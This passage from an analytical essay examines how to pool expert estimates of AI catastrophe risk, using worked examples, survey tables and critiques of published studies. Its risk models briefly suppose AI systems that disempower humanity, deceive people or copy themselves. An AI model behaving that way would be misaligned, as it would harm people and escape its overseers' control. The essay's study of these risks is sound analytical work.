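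A direct test would need many comparable cases. If a hundred independent systems each had a 0.41% chance of catastrophe, the chance of seeing no catastrophes would be 67%. At 2.52% each, it would be 8%. Seeing none would therefore favour the geometric figure of 0.41% by about eight to one, but a regulator deciding on the first system has no such record.

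## Pooling the parts of a risk model before or after running it

Many analysts calculate the probability of a catastrophe by breaking it into steps, estimating the chance of each step given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiplying those chances. Others feed estimates such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack into a simulation. If several assessors estimate the same inputs, the analyst can either run the model on each assessor's estimates and pool the results, or pool the estimates of each input and run the model once.

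Running the model for each assessor is a form of ETA. Pooling the answers first is a form of ATE, because the pooled answers define a single representative distribution. Under the linear pool, the order made no difference to expected harm. But it can when the analyst pools the parts, even with plain averages, because averaging the parts of several distributions doesn't produce the average of the distributions.

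For example, A and B each estimate a probability of catastrophe and the size of the loss. Multiplying each assessor's probability by their loss gives expected losses of $2 billion and $5 billion, which average $3.5 billion. Averaging the probabilities and losses first gives a 1.25% chance of losing $550 billion, or an expected loss of about $6.9 billion. That is more than either assessor expects, because it applies A's higher probability to a loss much larger than A predicted.

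### The covariance of the answers

Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps. Assessor i gives the first step a probability of pᵢ and the second step, if the first has happened, a probability of qᵢ. Write p̄ and q̄ for the averages over all n assessors. Then

(1/n) Σ pᵢqᵢ − p̄q̄ = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − p̄)(qᵢ − q̄),

as one can check by multiplying out the brackets. The left-hand side is the gap between multiplying first and pooling first. The right-hand side is the covariance of the assessors' answers. It is positive if people who give a high answer to one question tend to give a high answer to the other, and negative if they tend to give a low one.

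| Answers from two assessors | Multiply, then average | Average, then multiply | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (90%, 10%) and (10%, 90%) | 9% | 25% | −16 points |
| (90%, 90%) and (10%, 10%) | 41% | 25% | +16 points |

In both panels the average answer to each question is 50%, so pooling first gives 25%. In the top row, the assessors disagree about which step is the obstacle but agree that the chance of a catastrophe is 9%. In the bottom row, one assessor puts the chance at 81% and the other at 1%.

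If all the assessors agree on either step, the covariance is zero and the order doesn't matter. A gap therefore requires disagreement on both steps, and its sign depends on whether assessors with higher estimates for one step tend to have higher or lower estimates for the other.

The linear pool also implies a probability for each step, but it isn't the plain average. Its probability for the second step, given the first, is

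Σ pᵢqᵢ / Σ pᵢ,

which weights each assessor's answer to the second question by their answer to the first. This gives 18% for the top panel and 82% for the bottom one. Multiplying by the 50% for the first step then gives the correct 9% and 41%. The weights make sense because, if the first step happens, the assessor who expected it has gained credibility. To use them, though, the analyst has to know which answers came from the same person. A published table of average answers is not enough.

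The gap can grow quickly with the number of steps. If one assessor gives 99% for each of six steps and another gives 10% for each, their overall probabilities are 94% and one in a million, which average 47%. Averaging their estimates for each step first gives 54.5% per step and 2.6% overall.

The order still matters if the analyst pools with the geometric mean of odds. For the panel whose members both arrive at 9%, pooling first gives 25% and multiplying first gives 9%. For the other panel, the results are 25% and 17%. A geometric mean of the probabilities gives the same product in either order, since the logarithm of a product is a sum, but the pooled probabilities of an event and its opposite generally don't add up to 100%.

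The covariance describes how answers to different steps vary together across the panel, and it is easy to confuse with dependence between the steps. *What are the odds?* (2025), a commentary on a model of AI existential risk with four protective layers, notes that some layers may exist only if others do, so there might effectively be only two. An assessor can account for this by making each answer conditional on the earlier steps. Even if every assessor does this perfectly, their answers can still covary, because some people are more worried than others about every step.

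### Yearly hazards

The same thing happens over time, as in Ord's example of an institution that might fail. Suppose one assessor puts the chance of an AI catastrophe in any year, if none has happened yet, at 0.1%, and another puts it at 5%. These yearly chances are called hazards. Over 50 years, they imply total risks of 4.9% and 92.3%, which average about 49%. Averaging the hazards first gives 2.55% a year, which compounds to about 73%.

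Avoiding a catastrophe for 50 years requires 50 safe years in a row. If each assessor's yearly hazard is constant, an assessor who gives a lower hazard than another for one year does so for every year. The covariance is therefore positive, so averaging the hazards first always overstates the chance of a catastrophe within the 50 years.

The linear pool doesn't have a constant hazard, even though both assessors do. Its hazard after t years without a catastrophe is

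(h₁S₁ + h₂S₂) / (S₁ + S₂),

where h₁ and h₂ are the assessors' hazards, and S₁ = (1 − h₁)ᵗ and S₂ = (1 − h₂)ᵗ are the chances they gave to getting this far.

| Years without a catastrophe | Weight on the 5% assessor | Pooled hazard for the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.55% |
| 10 | 38% | 1.95% |
| 25 | 22% | 1.19% |
| 50 | 7% | 0.47% |

Both assessors think AI is no safer in year 50 than in year 1. The pooled hazard falls only because each safe year is evidence against the more worried assessor, who gave 50 safe years in a row a 7.7% chance.

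Constant hazards poorly describe the risk from a technology that changes as fast as AI. If both assessors expected the danger to grow each year, the pooled hazard might rise too. But each safe year would still shift weight towards the less worried assessor, so averaging the two hazards with equal weights would be wrong after the first year.

### "Dissolving" AI risk

In a 2022 essay, Alex Bates, who posts online as Froolow, turned a survey estimate of 18.7% into a headline figure of 1.6% by combining the answers differently. Bates wrote the essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic funder. The fund put the chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 15%, assuming someone builds AGI, and offered prizes for arguments that would change its mind.

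Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* uses a six-step model adapted from a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Forty-two people from online communities interested in AI risk estimated the probability of each step, assuming the earlier steps had happened. Fourteen of them described themselves as at least marginally expert.

| Step | All respondents | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
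| Aligned systems are much harder to build than attractive but misaligned ones | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI receives inputs that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| AGI goes on to disempower roughly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six | 18.7% | 29.6% |

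The figures for each step are geometric means of odds, converted back to probabilities. Bates changed answers of 0% to 1% and answers of 100% to 99% so that they could be pooled. The products were close to the respondents' direct answers about the overall risk, which came to 23.2% for everyone and 39.1% for the experts.

Bates then borrowed a method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why astronomers have found no signs of alien civilisations. Earlier authors had multiplied their best guess for each factor and concluded that there should be many civilisations. But if some factors could be many orders of magnitude lower than the best guess, there can be a substantial chance that humans are alone even when the average number of civilisations is large. To represent this uncertainty, Sandberg and his colleagues built thousands of artificial estimates by choosing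 a published value at random for each factor.

For AI, Bates built 5,000 artificial estimates, taking the answer to each question from a randomly chosen respondent. One estimate might combine a pessimist's view of alignment with an optimist's view of containment. Multiplying the answers within each estimate gave a probability below 3% in about half of the cases and 50% or higher in around 5% of them. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a probability of 1.6%, and the arithmetic mean of the probabilities is about 9.65%.

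The essay's explanation for the low result is that low answers and high answers don't cancel out. After four answers of 60%, a fifth answer of 10% brings the running product down to about 1%, and even an answer of 100% on the sixth step can't bring it back up. This explains why so many of the products are small, but it doesn't explain the fall from 18.7% to 1.6%. When an analyst draws each answer independently, the average product equals the product of the average answers, however widely the answers vary. In this survey the product of the arithmetic means is 9.74%, almost exactly what the resampling gave. (The small difference probably comes from missing answers.)

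The discussion that followed the essay supplied the other figures needed to separate the effect of the order from that of the pooling rule:

| Method | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Pool each step, then multiply | 9.74% | 18.7% |
| Multiply each respondent's own answers, then pool | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Mix answers across respondents, multiply, then pool | 9.65% | 1.6% |

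Most of the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% comes from using the geometric mean, which tends to give more extreme probabilities, at two different stages. Pooling the answers for single steps geometrically raised the result from 9.74% to 18.7% because most of those answers were high, while pooling the products geometrically lowered the result from 9.65% to 1.6% because most of the products were low. Multiplying each respondent's own answers, without mixing, already gives 2.3%.

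In the arithmetic column, the average of respondents' own products, 17.3%, is well above the product of the averages. The gap is due to covariance, as respondents who were relatively optimistic about one step tended to be optimistic about others. Mixing answers from different respondents removes this covariance, so it has the same effect on the arithmetic mean as pooling each step first.

### The objections and the reply

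Ross Rheingans-Yoo, who worked at the FTX Foundation but had no part in judging the contest, objected to the geometric mean. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the next coin has a 99% or a 1% chance of landing heads. The overall chance of heads is 50%, but the geometric mean of the two probabilities is about 10%. The same method also gives tails about a 10% chance, so the two add up to about 20% instead of 100%.

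That example counts against the geometric mean of probabilities, but the essay used the geometric mean of odds, which gives the correct 50%. Rheingans-Yoo agreed that odds were better but, like Ord, thought they could still lead to bad decisions. Suppose a bet wins $80 or loses $20, and the chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The bet is worth $5 on average, but using the geometric mean of odds gives an expected loss of $11. Rheingans-Yoo accepted pooling different people's forecasts geometrically, but argued that someone with a distribution over probabilities should act on its arithmetic mean.

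Another reader pointed out a contradiction in the results. The essay gave a 7.6% chance of living in a world where the risk is above 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 2.66 percentage points to the overall probability, so it can't be 1.6%.

This objection is correct if the 5,000 products describe possible worlds, which is how the essay presents them. In that case, the comparison with alien civilisations also fails. If a coin toss creates either 10 billion civilisations or none, the average of 5 billion is a bad guide to whether any exist. But if the toss decides whether the risk of catastrophe is 3% or 33%, the chance of a catastrophe is the average, 18%.

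The author replied that it was unclear whether the products were more like people's forecasts or like possible outcomes, and only weakly preferred the geometric mean. The choice mattered for the contest because the Future Fund had said that an estimate below 7% would be a major change from its own. The geometric mean was 1.6%, which is below that threshold, while the arithmetic mean was 9.65%.

Other critics objected more to the mixing than to the geometric mean. One argued that each respondent's total should be calculated first and the totals then pooled, which gives 2.3% with geometric pooling. Bates had already described the method as "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". After comparing the mixed and unmixed results, the author estimated that mixing might have roughly halved the answer, and considered this tolerable when the inputs were uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

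Whether to keep the correlations depends on where they come from. If respondents expect both alignment and containment to be easy because of a considered view of how AI will develop, mixing their answers discards information. If the correlation only reflects some people's general optimism and others' pessimism, it is a shared error, and there is some reason to remove it. But mixing removes both kinds of correlation, and it may produce combinations of answers that no respondent believes.

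The geometric results were also sensitive to a few low answers. Removing the lowest 10% of answers raised the geometric mean from 1.6% to about 7%. Bates also tried merging the six steps into four, which made very low-risk worlds less common but hardly changed the geometric mean.

Bates's main reply was that the whole distribution matters more than any summary of it. Suppose a realtor tells a homebuyer that houses in the area have a 10% chance of catching fire each year, and a builder then says that houses wired by an electrician called Smith have a 50% chance and the others 1%. The buyer should find out who wired the house, then reject it if it was Smith and stop worrying if it wasn't, because insuring against a 10% risk suits neither kind of house. Similarly, Bates recommends spending more on finding out whether the world is high-risk or low-risk, and preparing a strategy for each.

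This advice is good when the spread describes real differences between worlds that someone could discover. Rheingans-Yoo answered that a single probability can be split up in many ways. A 10% chance of drawing a dangerous ball could be an even chance of 9.9% or 10.1%, an even chance of 1% or 19%, or a 10% chance of 99.1% and a 90% chance of 0.1%. Which description is useful depends on which stage of the draw people can influence.

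The survey contains no information about this. A respondent who answers 50% might think the outcome is a pure toss-up, or might be sure that alignment is either very easy or very hard without knowing which. The two have different distributions over worlds, but the method treats them identically. The spread of the 5,000 products therefore measures how much the respondents disagree. Getting the builder's kind of information would require also asking each respondent what they think the risk depends on.

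### Models of AI-enabled cybercrime

Two papers from December 2025 use a more elaborate model and keep each expert's answers together. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. It calculates the expected annual damage from each kind by multiplying four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. The probability of success is itself the product of the probabilities of completing each required step, such as getting into the network and moving between machines.

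Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the factors for one of the nine models, in which criminals attack small businesses with ransomware. The researchers asked them what value each factor would have if attackers had full access to an AI system and a given test task were the hardest it could solve. With ten factors and five levels of AI ability, a full set of answers would have 50 entries per expert. To reduce the work, the researchers did not ask about any step that already succeeds at least 85% of the time without AI. AI could raise the success rate of each of those steps by a factor of at most 1.18, which limits what the model can miss through them.

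For each entry, the experts gave a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lay within the range. They answered alone, discussed their reasoning in an online workshop run by experienced forecasters, and then answered alone again. According to the companion methodology paper by Murray and colleagues, the group sees median answers before the discussion, which limits the influence of outliers, and nobody has to move towards a consensus.

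Murray and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to each of the experts' second-round answers rather than averaging the answers before the simulation. In each run, they picked one of the nine experts with equal probability, drew a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and calculated the damage. The combined results are an equally weighted linear pool of the nine experts' separate results.

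This is ETA, in the terms used for A and B. Each run calculates an expected annual damage from one expert's beliefs, and the pooling comes afterwards. The mean of all the runs is the average of the nine experts' expected damages, so it includes the covariance between their answers. Linearly pooling their complete loss distributions would give the same mean.

Fitting distributions before combining the answers avoids another error. Murray and colleagues note that experts tend to report the most likely value rather than the mean, and that combining such values directly is statistically unsound. For quantities without a natural upper limit, they use a distribution whose mean is (a + 4m + b)/6, where m is the most likely value and a and b are the ends of the range. If an expert thinks the damage per attack is most likely $2 million but could be anything from $1 million to $15 million, the mean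 is $4 million. An analyst who multiplied the most likely values would use half the expected damage even before pooling the estimates.

It is less clear which order the researchers used for simulated experts. Because human experts are scarce, they also prompted a language model to answer as five cybersecurity specialists, and the other eight attack models depend on these answers. The methodology paper describes taking a simple average of the five estimates for each quantity, which pools the parts first. The cybercrime paper describes drawing from one expert at a time and makes no exception for simulated ones.

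The difference could matter most for quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack. The human experts disagreed much more about these than about probabilities, and that disagreement grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Murray and colleagues suggest that this may partly reflect genuine uncertainty about what advanced AI would mean for attackers, and that probabilities also have less room to vary because they can't exceed 100%. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their quantities were sometimes up to 70% lower.

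Suppose one expert predicts 100 successful attacks costing $10 million each, and another predicts 1,000 attacks costing $1 million each. Both expect $1 billion of damage, but averaging the factors before multiplying them gives 550 attacks costing $5.5 million each, or about $3 billion. When the factors are two probabilities, averaging before multiplying and averaging afterward can differ by at most 25 percentage points, but there is no such limit when the factors are a number of attacks and a dollar cost.

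The methodology paper gives another reason to keep an expert's answers together. In discussing how finely to divide a model, Murray and colleagues warn that experts may imagine different mechanisms for the same attack. Combining one expert's answer about a step with another's about the next can then produce a result that fits no coherent scenario. Drawing from one expert at a time avoids this, as long as each expert has a consistent attack in mind.

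Running the model before pooling the experts' estimates also preserves each expert's mistakes. One expert gave a value for AI-assisted attackers that was only a third of the value without AI, apparently having overlooked the baseline. Since the factors multiply, this cut the expert's whole damage estimate to a third of what the baseline value would have given. The mistake affected only about one run in nine, but the other eight experts' answers could not correct it within those runs. Experts with unusual views were also not consistently less certain. The correlation between an expert's distance from the group average and the width of their range varied from 0.08 to 0.8.

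Because the experts gave ranges for average values, the spread of the results shows uncertainty about the expected annual damage, not how much the damage varies from year to year. An analyst therefore can't calculate the expected shortfall of the loss from the worst 1% of runs, because they don't represent the worst 1% of years. Murray and colleagues say their method probably underestimates the total risk when extreme losses are common, and they recommend modelling those losses separately.

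Covariance can also be lost within a single expert's answers. An expert who is unsure how useful AI will be to criminals might think that either 100 attackers will each have a 1% chance of success, or 300 attackers will each have a 3% chance. If these are equally likely, the expected number of successes is 5. Drawing the two factors independently gives an average of 200 attackers and an average chance of 2%, so the expected number is only 4. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they do not measure the covariance between the number of attackers and the probability of success, although more people would probably attempt an attack that was more likely to work.

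## How published AI risk studies order the steps

Most published estimates of AI catastrophe risk come from panels whose members give a probability directly, without modeling the steps that lead to catastrophe. Researchers then report the panel's median or mean. They don't call their methods evaluate-then-aggregate or aggregate-then-evaluate, but the order is clear from what they calculate for each respondent and what they calculate after combining the answers. Some studies use both orders.

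### Ratios of medians and medians of ratios

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere who make monthly forecasts about AI. The panel's ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered catastrophes and also included members of the public and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments).

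The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports experts' answers to several questions, including one about an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The experts answered it for two scenarios. Under slow progress, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and under rapid progress it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

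| Catastrophe by | Median, slow progress | Median, rapid progress | Ratio of the medians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

The Forecasting Research Institute summarises this as a five-fold increase in risk, which fits 2050 and 2100 but not 2030. The calculation follows ATE because it first reduces the forecasts for each scenario to their median, then divides one median by the other.

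Under ETA, an analyst would divide each expert's rapid-progress forecast by the same expert's slow-progress forecast, then take the median of these ratios, which could give a quite different answer. If three experts' forecasts go from 1% to 10%, from 2% to 20% and from 8% to 8%, the medians are again 2% and 10%, a fivefold increase, but the median ratio is 10.

The cybercrime results also follow ATE. The median expert predicts that Americans will report losses of $46 billion to the FBI in 2031 under slow progress and $70 billion under rapid progress, and the Forecasting Research Institute describes the second figure as 52% higher. In the institute's separate study of AI-enabled biological risk, the median expert's annual probability was 0.3%, or 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities. Dividing those medians gives a factor of five, but the median of the experts' individual factors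 may be different.

Another result in the same wave used evaluate-then-aggregate (ETA). To find how much of the total risk of global catastrophe this century experts attribute to AI, the researchers divided each respondent's probability of an AI catastrophe by their probability of a catastrophe from any cause, then took the median of these ratios. The median was 67% under rapid progress and roughly 30% under slow progress.

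Under rapid progress, the other order gives the same answer. The median probability is 10% for an AI catastrophe and 15% for a catastrophe from any cause, and 10% is 67% of 15%. But the agreement was not inevitable, as three invented experts show:

| Expert | AI catastrophe | Any catastrophe | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| Second | 10% | 15% | 67% |
| Third | 20% | 50% | 40% |
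| Median | 10% | 15% | 40% |

These experts have the same two medians as the real panel, but their median share is 40%. Subtracting one median from the other is also unreliable. It gives a 5% risk from causes other than AI, but the median of the three experts' own figures for that risk (9%, 5% and 30%) is 9%.

For slow progress, the Forecasting Research Institute reports a median of 2% for AI catastrophe but no median for catastrophe from any cause. The two orders would give the same result if the unreported median were about 6.7%. The ratio of medians would be 40% if that median were 5%, and 20% if it were 10%.

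The median share describes how a typical expert divides up the risk. A government splitting a budget between AI and other dangers might prefer the share implied by the linear pool, which is the average AI probability divided by the average total. This share gives more weight to experts who think a catastrophe of any kind is likely. For the three invented experts it is 41%, which is close to the median share.

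### Averages over levels of severity

The panel's catastrophe question has a single threshold. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked for something closer to a full distribution of harm. They surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own.

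The survey covered 24 kinds of AI risk over five years. For each risk they rated, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity. The levels covered ten types of harm, including these two:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
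| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

The study reports an expected severity for each risk, on the scale from 1 to 5, and a probability of catastrophe. For "dangerous capabilities" (such as AI systems able to deceive, design weapons or copy themselves), the averages across the experts are 3.49 and 21.5% if organisations and governments add no new safeguards. Expected severity and the chance of reaching a given severity level are both expectations, so ETA and ATE give the same result here.

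The scale itself has a large effect, though. Most levels stand for losses about a hundred times as large as the level below, so moving up one point means multiplying the loss by a hundred. An average on this scale behaves like an average of logarithms, and gives little weight to rare but enormous losses. The 3.49 for dangerous capabilities falls between "substantial" and "severe". But if every catastrophe cost at least $100 billion, a 21.5% chance of one would mean an expected loss of at least $21.5 billion, more than twice the upper limit for "severe". (The real figure could be lower, because a catastrophe in the survey might involve deaths or the collapse of democracy instead of financial loss.)

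The scores also hide disagreement. An expert who puts all 100 points on "substantial" has an expected severity of 3, and so does an expert who puts 50 points on "negligible" and 50 on "catastrophic". The mean and median of their scores are both 3, although one rules out a catastrophe and the other gives it even odds.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts' median scores cluster around "substantial" even though the experts disagree sharply about how likely catastrophe is. The experts disagreed most about risks with no historical record to base an estimate on, such as misaligned AI and dangerous capabilities.

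The spread of the experts' answers can be roughly estimated from the published confidence intervals. For dangerous capabilities, the mean is 21.5%, with a 95% interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. About 120 experts rated this risk, which implies a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points. That is larger than the mean, and nobody can answer below zero, so a minority of experts must have given very high probabilities, and the median is probably well below 21.5%.

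With this much spread, the order would matter for a tail measure such as the average severity in the worst 10% of cases. Under ATE with the linear pool, that measure is 5, the maximum, because catastrophe makes up 21.5% of the pooled distribution. Under ETA, every expert who put the chance of catastrophe below 10% has a figure below 5, which lowers the average across experts. Anyone could calculate the gap from the study's public data.

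The mean probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The University of Queensland (2026), where some of the researchers work, announced this as what "experts believe". But a mean of at least 10% doesn't show that most experts put the probability that high. If three quarters of a panel say 3% and the rest say 40%, the mean is about 12%. In the paper, Saeri and colleagues more carefully describe the figures as panel means and 10% as a reference level for comparing risks.

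Adding the 18 risks together would not give the total risk either. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing one, but it might be little more than the 21.5% for the largest risk if they were different descriptions of the same few events. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the total, and they warn that the risks are probably correlated.

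ETA can't produce the total either, because it would need each expert's view of all 24 risks and how they overlap. The experts rated only the risks in which they claimed expertise, between eight and nine each on average. The number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Differences between the ratings of two risks therefore partly reflect who rated them, and specialists may be unusually worried about the risk they chose to study.

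The expert panel's ninth wave provides a rough check. Its median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, and a 25% chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2031. Multiplying these gives about a 16% chance of such an event by 2031. The Delphi study gives dangerous capabilities alone a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even though its death threshold is 20,000 times higher. Different experts, the inclusion of harms such as the loss of democracy, and the use of means instead of medians could all contribute to the gap.

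### Medians of very skewed forecasts

The expert panel's use of medians follows the practice of an earlier project, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts made forecasts, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade each other in teams. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, summarises the AI results. "Catastrophe" again means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" means that fewer than 5,000 people survive.

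| Group (medians) | AI catastrophe by 2030 | AI catastrophe by 2100 | AI extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.01% | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 0.35% | 12% | 3% |

For an odd number of forecasters, an analyst can take the median before or after converting the forecasts to another scale, such as from a risk by 2100 to a risk per year, and get the same answer. This isn't true of the mean, as Ord's example of the institution's lifespan showed. But the mean of a sum always equals the sum of the means, while the median of a sum can differ from the sum of the medians.

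The tournament's results show the problem with adding medians. The superforecasters' median probabilities of extinction by 2100 were 0.38% from AI, 0.074% from nuclear weapons, 0.012% from pathogens and 0.0043% from natural causes other than disease. These add up to 0.47%, but when the organisers asked separately about extinction from any cause, the median was 1%.

Unlisted dangers might explain some of the difference, and the pathogen figures come from a separate survey after the tournament. But taking the median for each danger separately can produce such a gap on its own. If three forecasters each see a 1% chance of extinction from a different danger and none from the others, the median for every danger is zero, although all three put the total at 1%. Adding up each person's answers first, as ETA does, or asking about the total directly would give the panel's view of the total.

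The individual forecasts are public, so one can see how much the medians leave out. For AI extinction by 2100, the highest superforecaster estimate is about 100 billion times the lowest estimate above zero. Across all groups, 7 of 163 forecasters answered exactly zero, which would make a geometric mean zero for the whole panel. Without those seven, and with each forecast converted to a constant yearly risk, the usual rules give:

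| Pooling rule | Risk per year | The same risk continued to 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.120% | 8.9% |
| Median | 0.013% | 1.0% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.005% | 0.4% |

The 8.9% somewhat overstates the average forecast for the whole period, because it comes from averaging the yearly risks and then compounding the result. The mean is still clearly several times the median. A reader who sees only the median learns nothing about the minority who think extinction is fairly likely, and that minority accounts for most of the expected harm under a linear pool.

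The same contrast appears in a 2023 survey of AI experts. *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk Forecast?* reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Either figure could appear in a headline as the experts' estimate, but only the median is below 10%.

Choosing which forecasters to count can matter more than choosing a pooling rule. The tournament's organizers could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so they also rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts. Hadshar reports that the fifth of AI experts who did this best had a median forecast of 0.24% for AI extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for all the AI experts. The two medians differ by more than a factor of ten, and the lower one comes from five people. Nobody knows yet whether people who are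 better at predicting their colleagues' forecasts are also more accurate about events decades away.

The first evidence on accuracy doesn't settle whom to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scored forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions whose outcomes were known by 2025. The median forecast was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation. This supports combining forecasts, but it doesn't show that the median is better than a linear pool, because the comparison is with individuals. The evidence also comes from short-range questions, many of them about slow trends.

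The experts predicted AI progress better than the superforecasters did. Across four benchmarks, they had given an average probability of 24.6% to the outcomes that occurred, compared with 9.7% for the superforecasters. But the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between a person's short-range accuracy and their view of long-range risk. An analyst therefore has little basis for weighting the forecasters by their record, including for giving more weight to the experts' higher estimates of catastrophe.

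### Panels with two camps

A median is most informative when many estimates are close to it. In the tournament, the estimates of superforecasters and experts stayed far apart. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views during four months of discussion, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

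In April and May 2023, the same organisation tried again with 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. Eleven were sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and eleven were concerned experts. They spent eight weeks reading, talking and looking for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the sceptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. The answer to one of the best questions they found would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

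The researchers report the two medians separately, which leaves the choice of pooling rule to the reader. Pooling the two medians with equal weights gives very different answers for this question, but not for a broader one about the next thousand years:

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned | Linear pool | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
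| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 35% | 35% |

Neither 10.1% nor 1.7% describes what a typical member of either camp believes. The camps have equal weight because the organisers chose to recruit eleven people for each, so the weights are not evidence about which side is right.

The median of all 22 forecasts would be an even stranger summary. If every sceptic's forecast is lower than every concerned participant's, the median is halfway between the highest sceptic forecast and the lowest concerned forecast. The other 20 forecasts affect it only by being above or below it. If the organisers had recruited one more sceptic, the median would fall to the highest sceptic forecast.

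The thousand-year question covers more outcomes, including major declines in population and very low well-being, so the two rows of the table don't measure the same thing. Still, the narrower gap suggests that part of the disagreement is about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. If a harm measure counts only losses before 2100, this disagreement about timing makes the two groups' risk estimates differ.

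The camps may also agree on what to do even if they disagree on the probability. Many of the sceptics considered their own forecasts worryingly high. If a regulator tolerated a risk of at most 0.1%, both camps' medians would exceed that limit, as would any figure between them, so the regulator would find the risk too high regardless of the order of the steps or the pooling rule. Hadshar also reports that superforecasters and experts in the tournament both gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential catastrophes.

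Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found a similar division among 111 AI experts. One cluster sees AI as a tool that people can control, and the other sees future AI as an agent that people may be unable to control. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), participants' average rating of the statement that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks of AI was 3.13, close to neutral. The average was 3.57 among people working in industry and 1.57 among safety researchers. Most participants came from universities, and a different mix of professions would have given a different average.

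### Ratings without probabilities

An analyst can average Field's ratings but can't turn them into a probability of catastrophe. Someone who strongly disagrees that people overstate the risk might put it at 5% or at 90%. Analysts face the same problem when AI developers and outside reviewers publish a category or a criticism instead of a probability distribution.

Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that the AI developer Anthropic had rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from its Claude Mythos 5.2 model as low. The same month METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had published in August and said it understated how much AI was accelerating the company's research. The two views are hard to combine because neither statement includes a probability for any size of loss.

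Aggregate-then-evaluate can't begin without such probabilities, because its first step is to combine distributions. The label "low" is already the result of an evaluation, in which someone judged the evidence, applied a measure and compared the result with a standard. The label does not preserve the distribution behind it. METR's criticism concerns an input to that judgement. If AI speeds up research more than the company reported, the chance of a catastrophe may be higher, but the criticism doesn't include an estimate of how much higher.

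ETA can do slightly more with categories because an analyst can combine labels directly, for instance by adopting the most worrying one. This makes sense only if the assessors mean the same thing by their labels. Suppose one assessor calls a risk low when the chance of a catastrophe is below 1%, and another when the expected loss is below $3 billion. B's estimate of a 0.5% chance of losing $1,000 billion is then low only by the first standard, and A's estimate of a 2% chance of losing $100 billion is low only by the second.

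Publishing the definitions would help only partly. If "low" means a probability below 1% and "moderate" means 1% to 10%, the linear pool of one low rating and one moderate rating could be anywhere from 0.5% to 5.5%, so the system might pass or fail at a tolerance of 1%. To calculate expected harm, the analyst would also need an upper limit on the loss. Even the Delphi study, whose experts did attach probabilities to each level, doesn't give an expected loss without further assumptions, because its top level has no clear upper limit.

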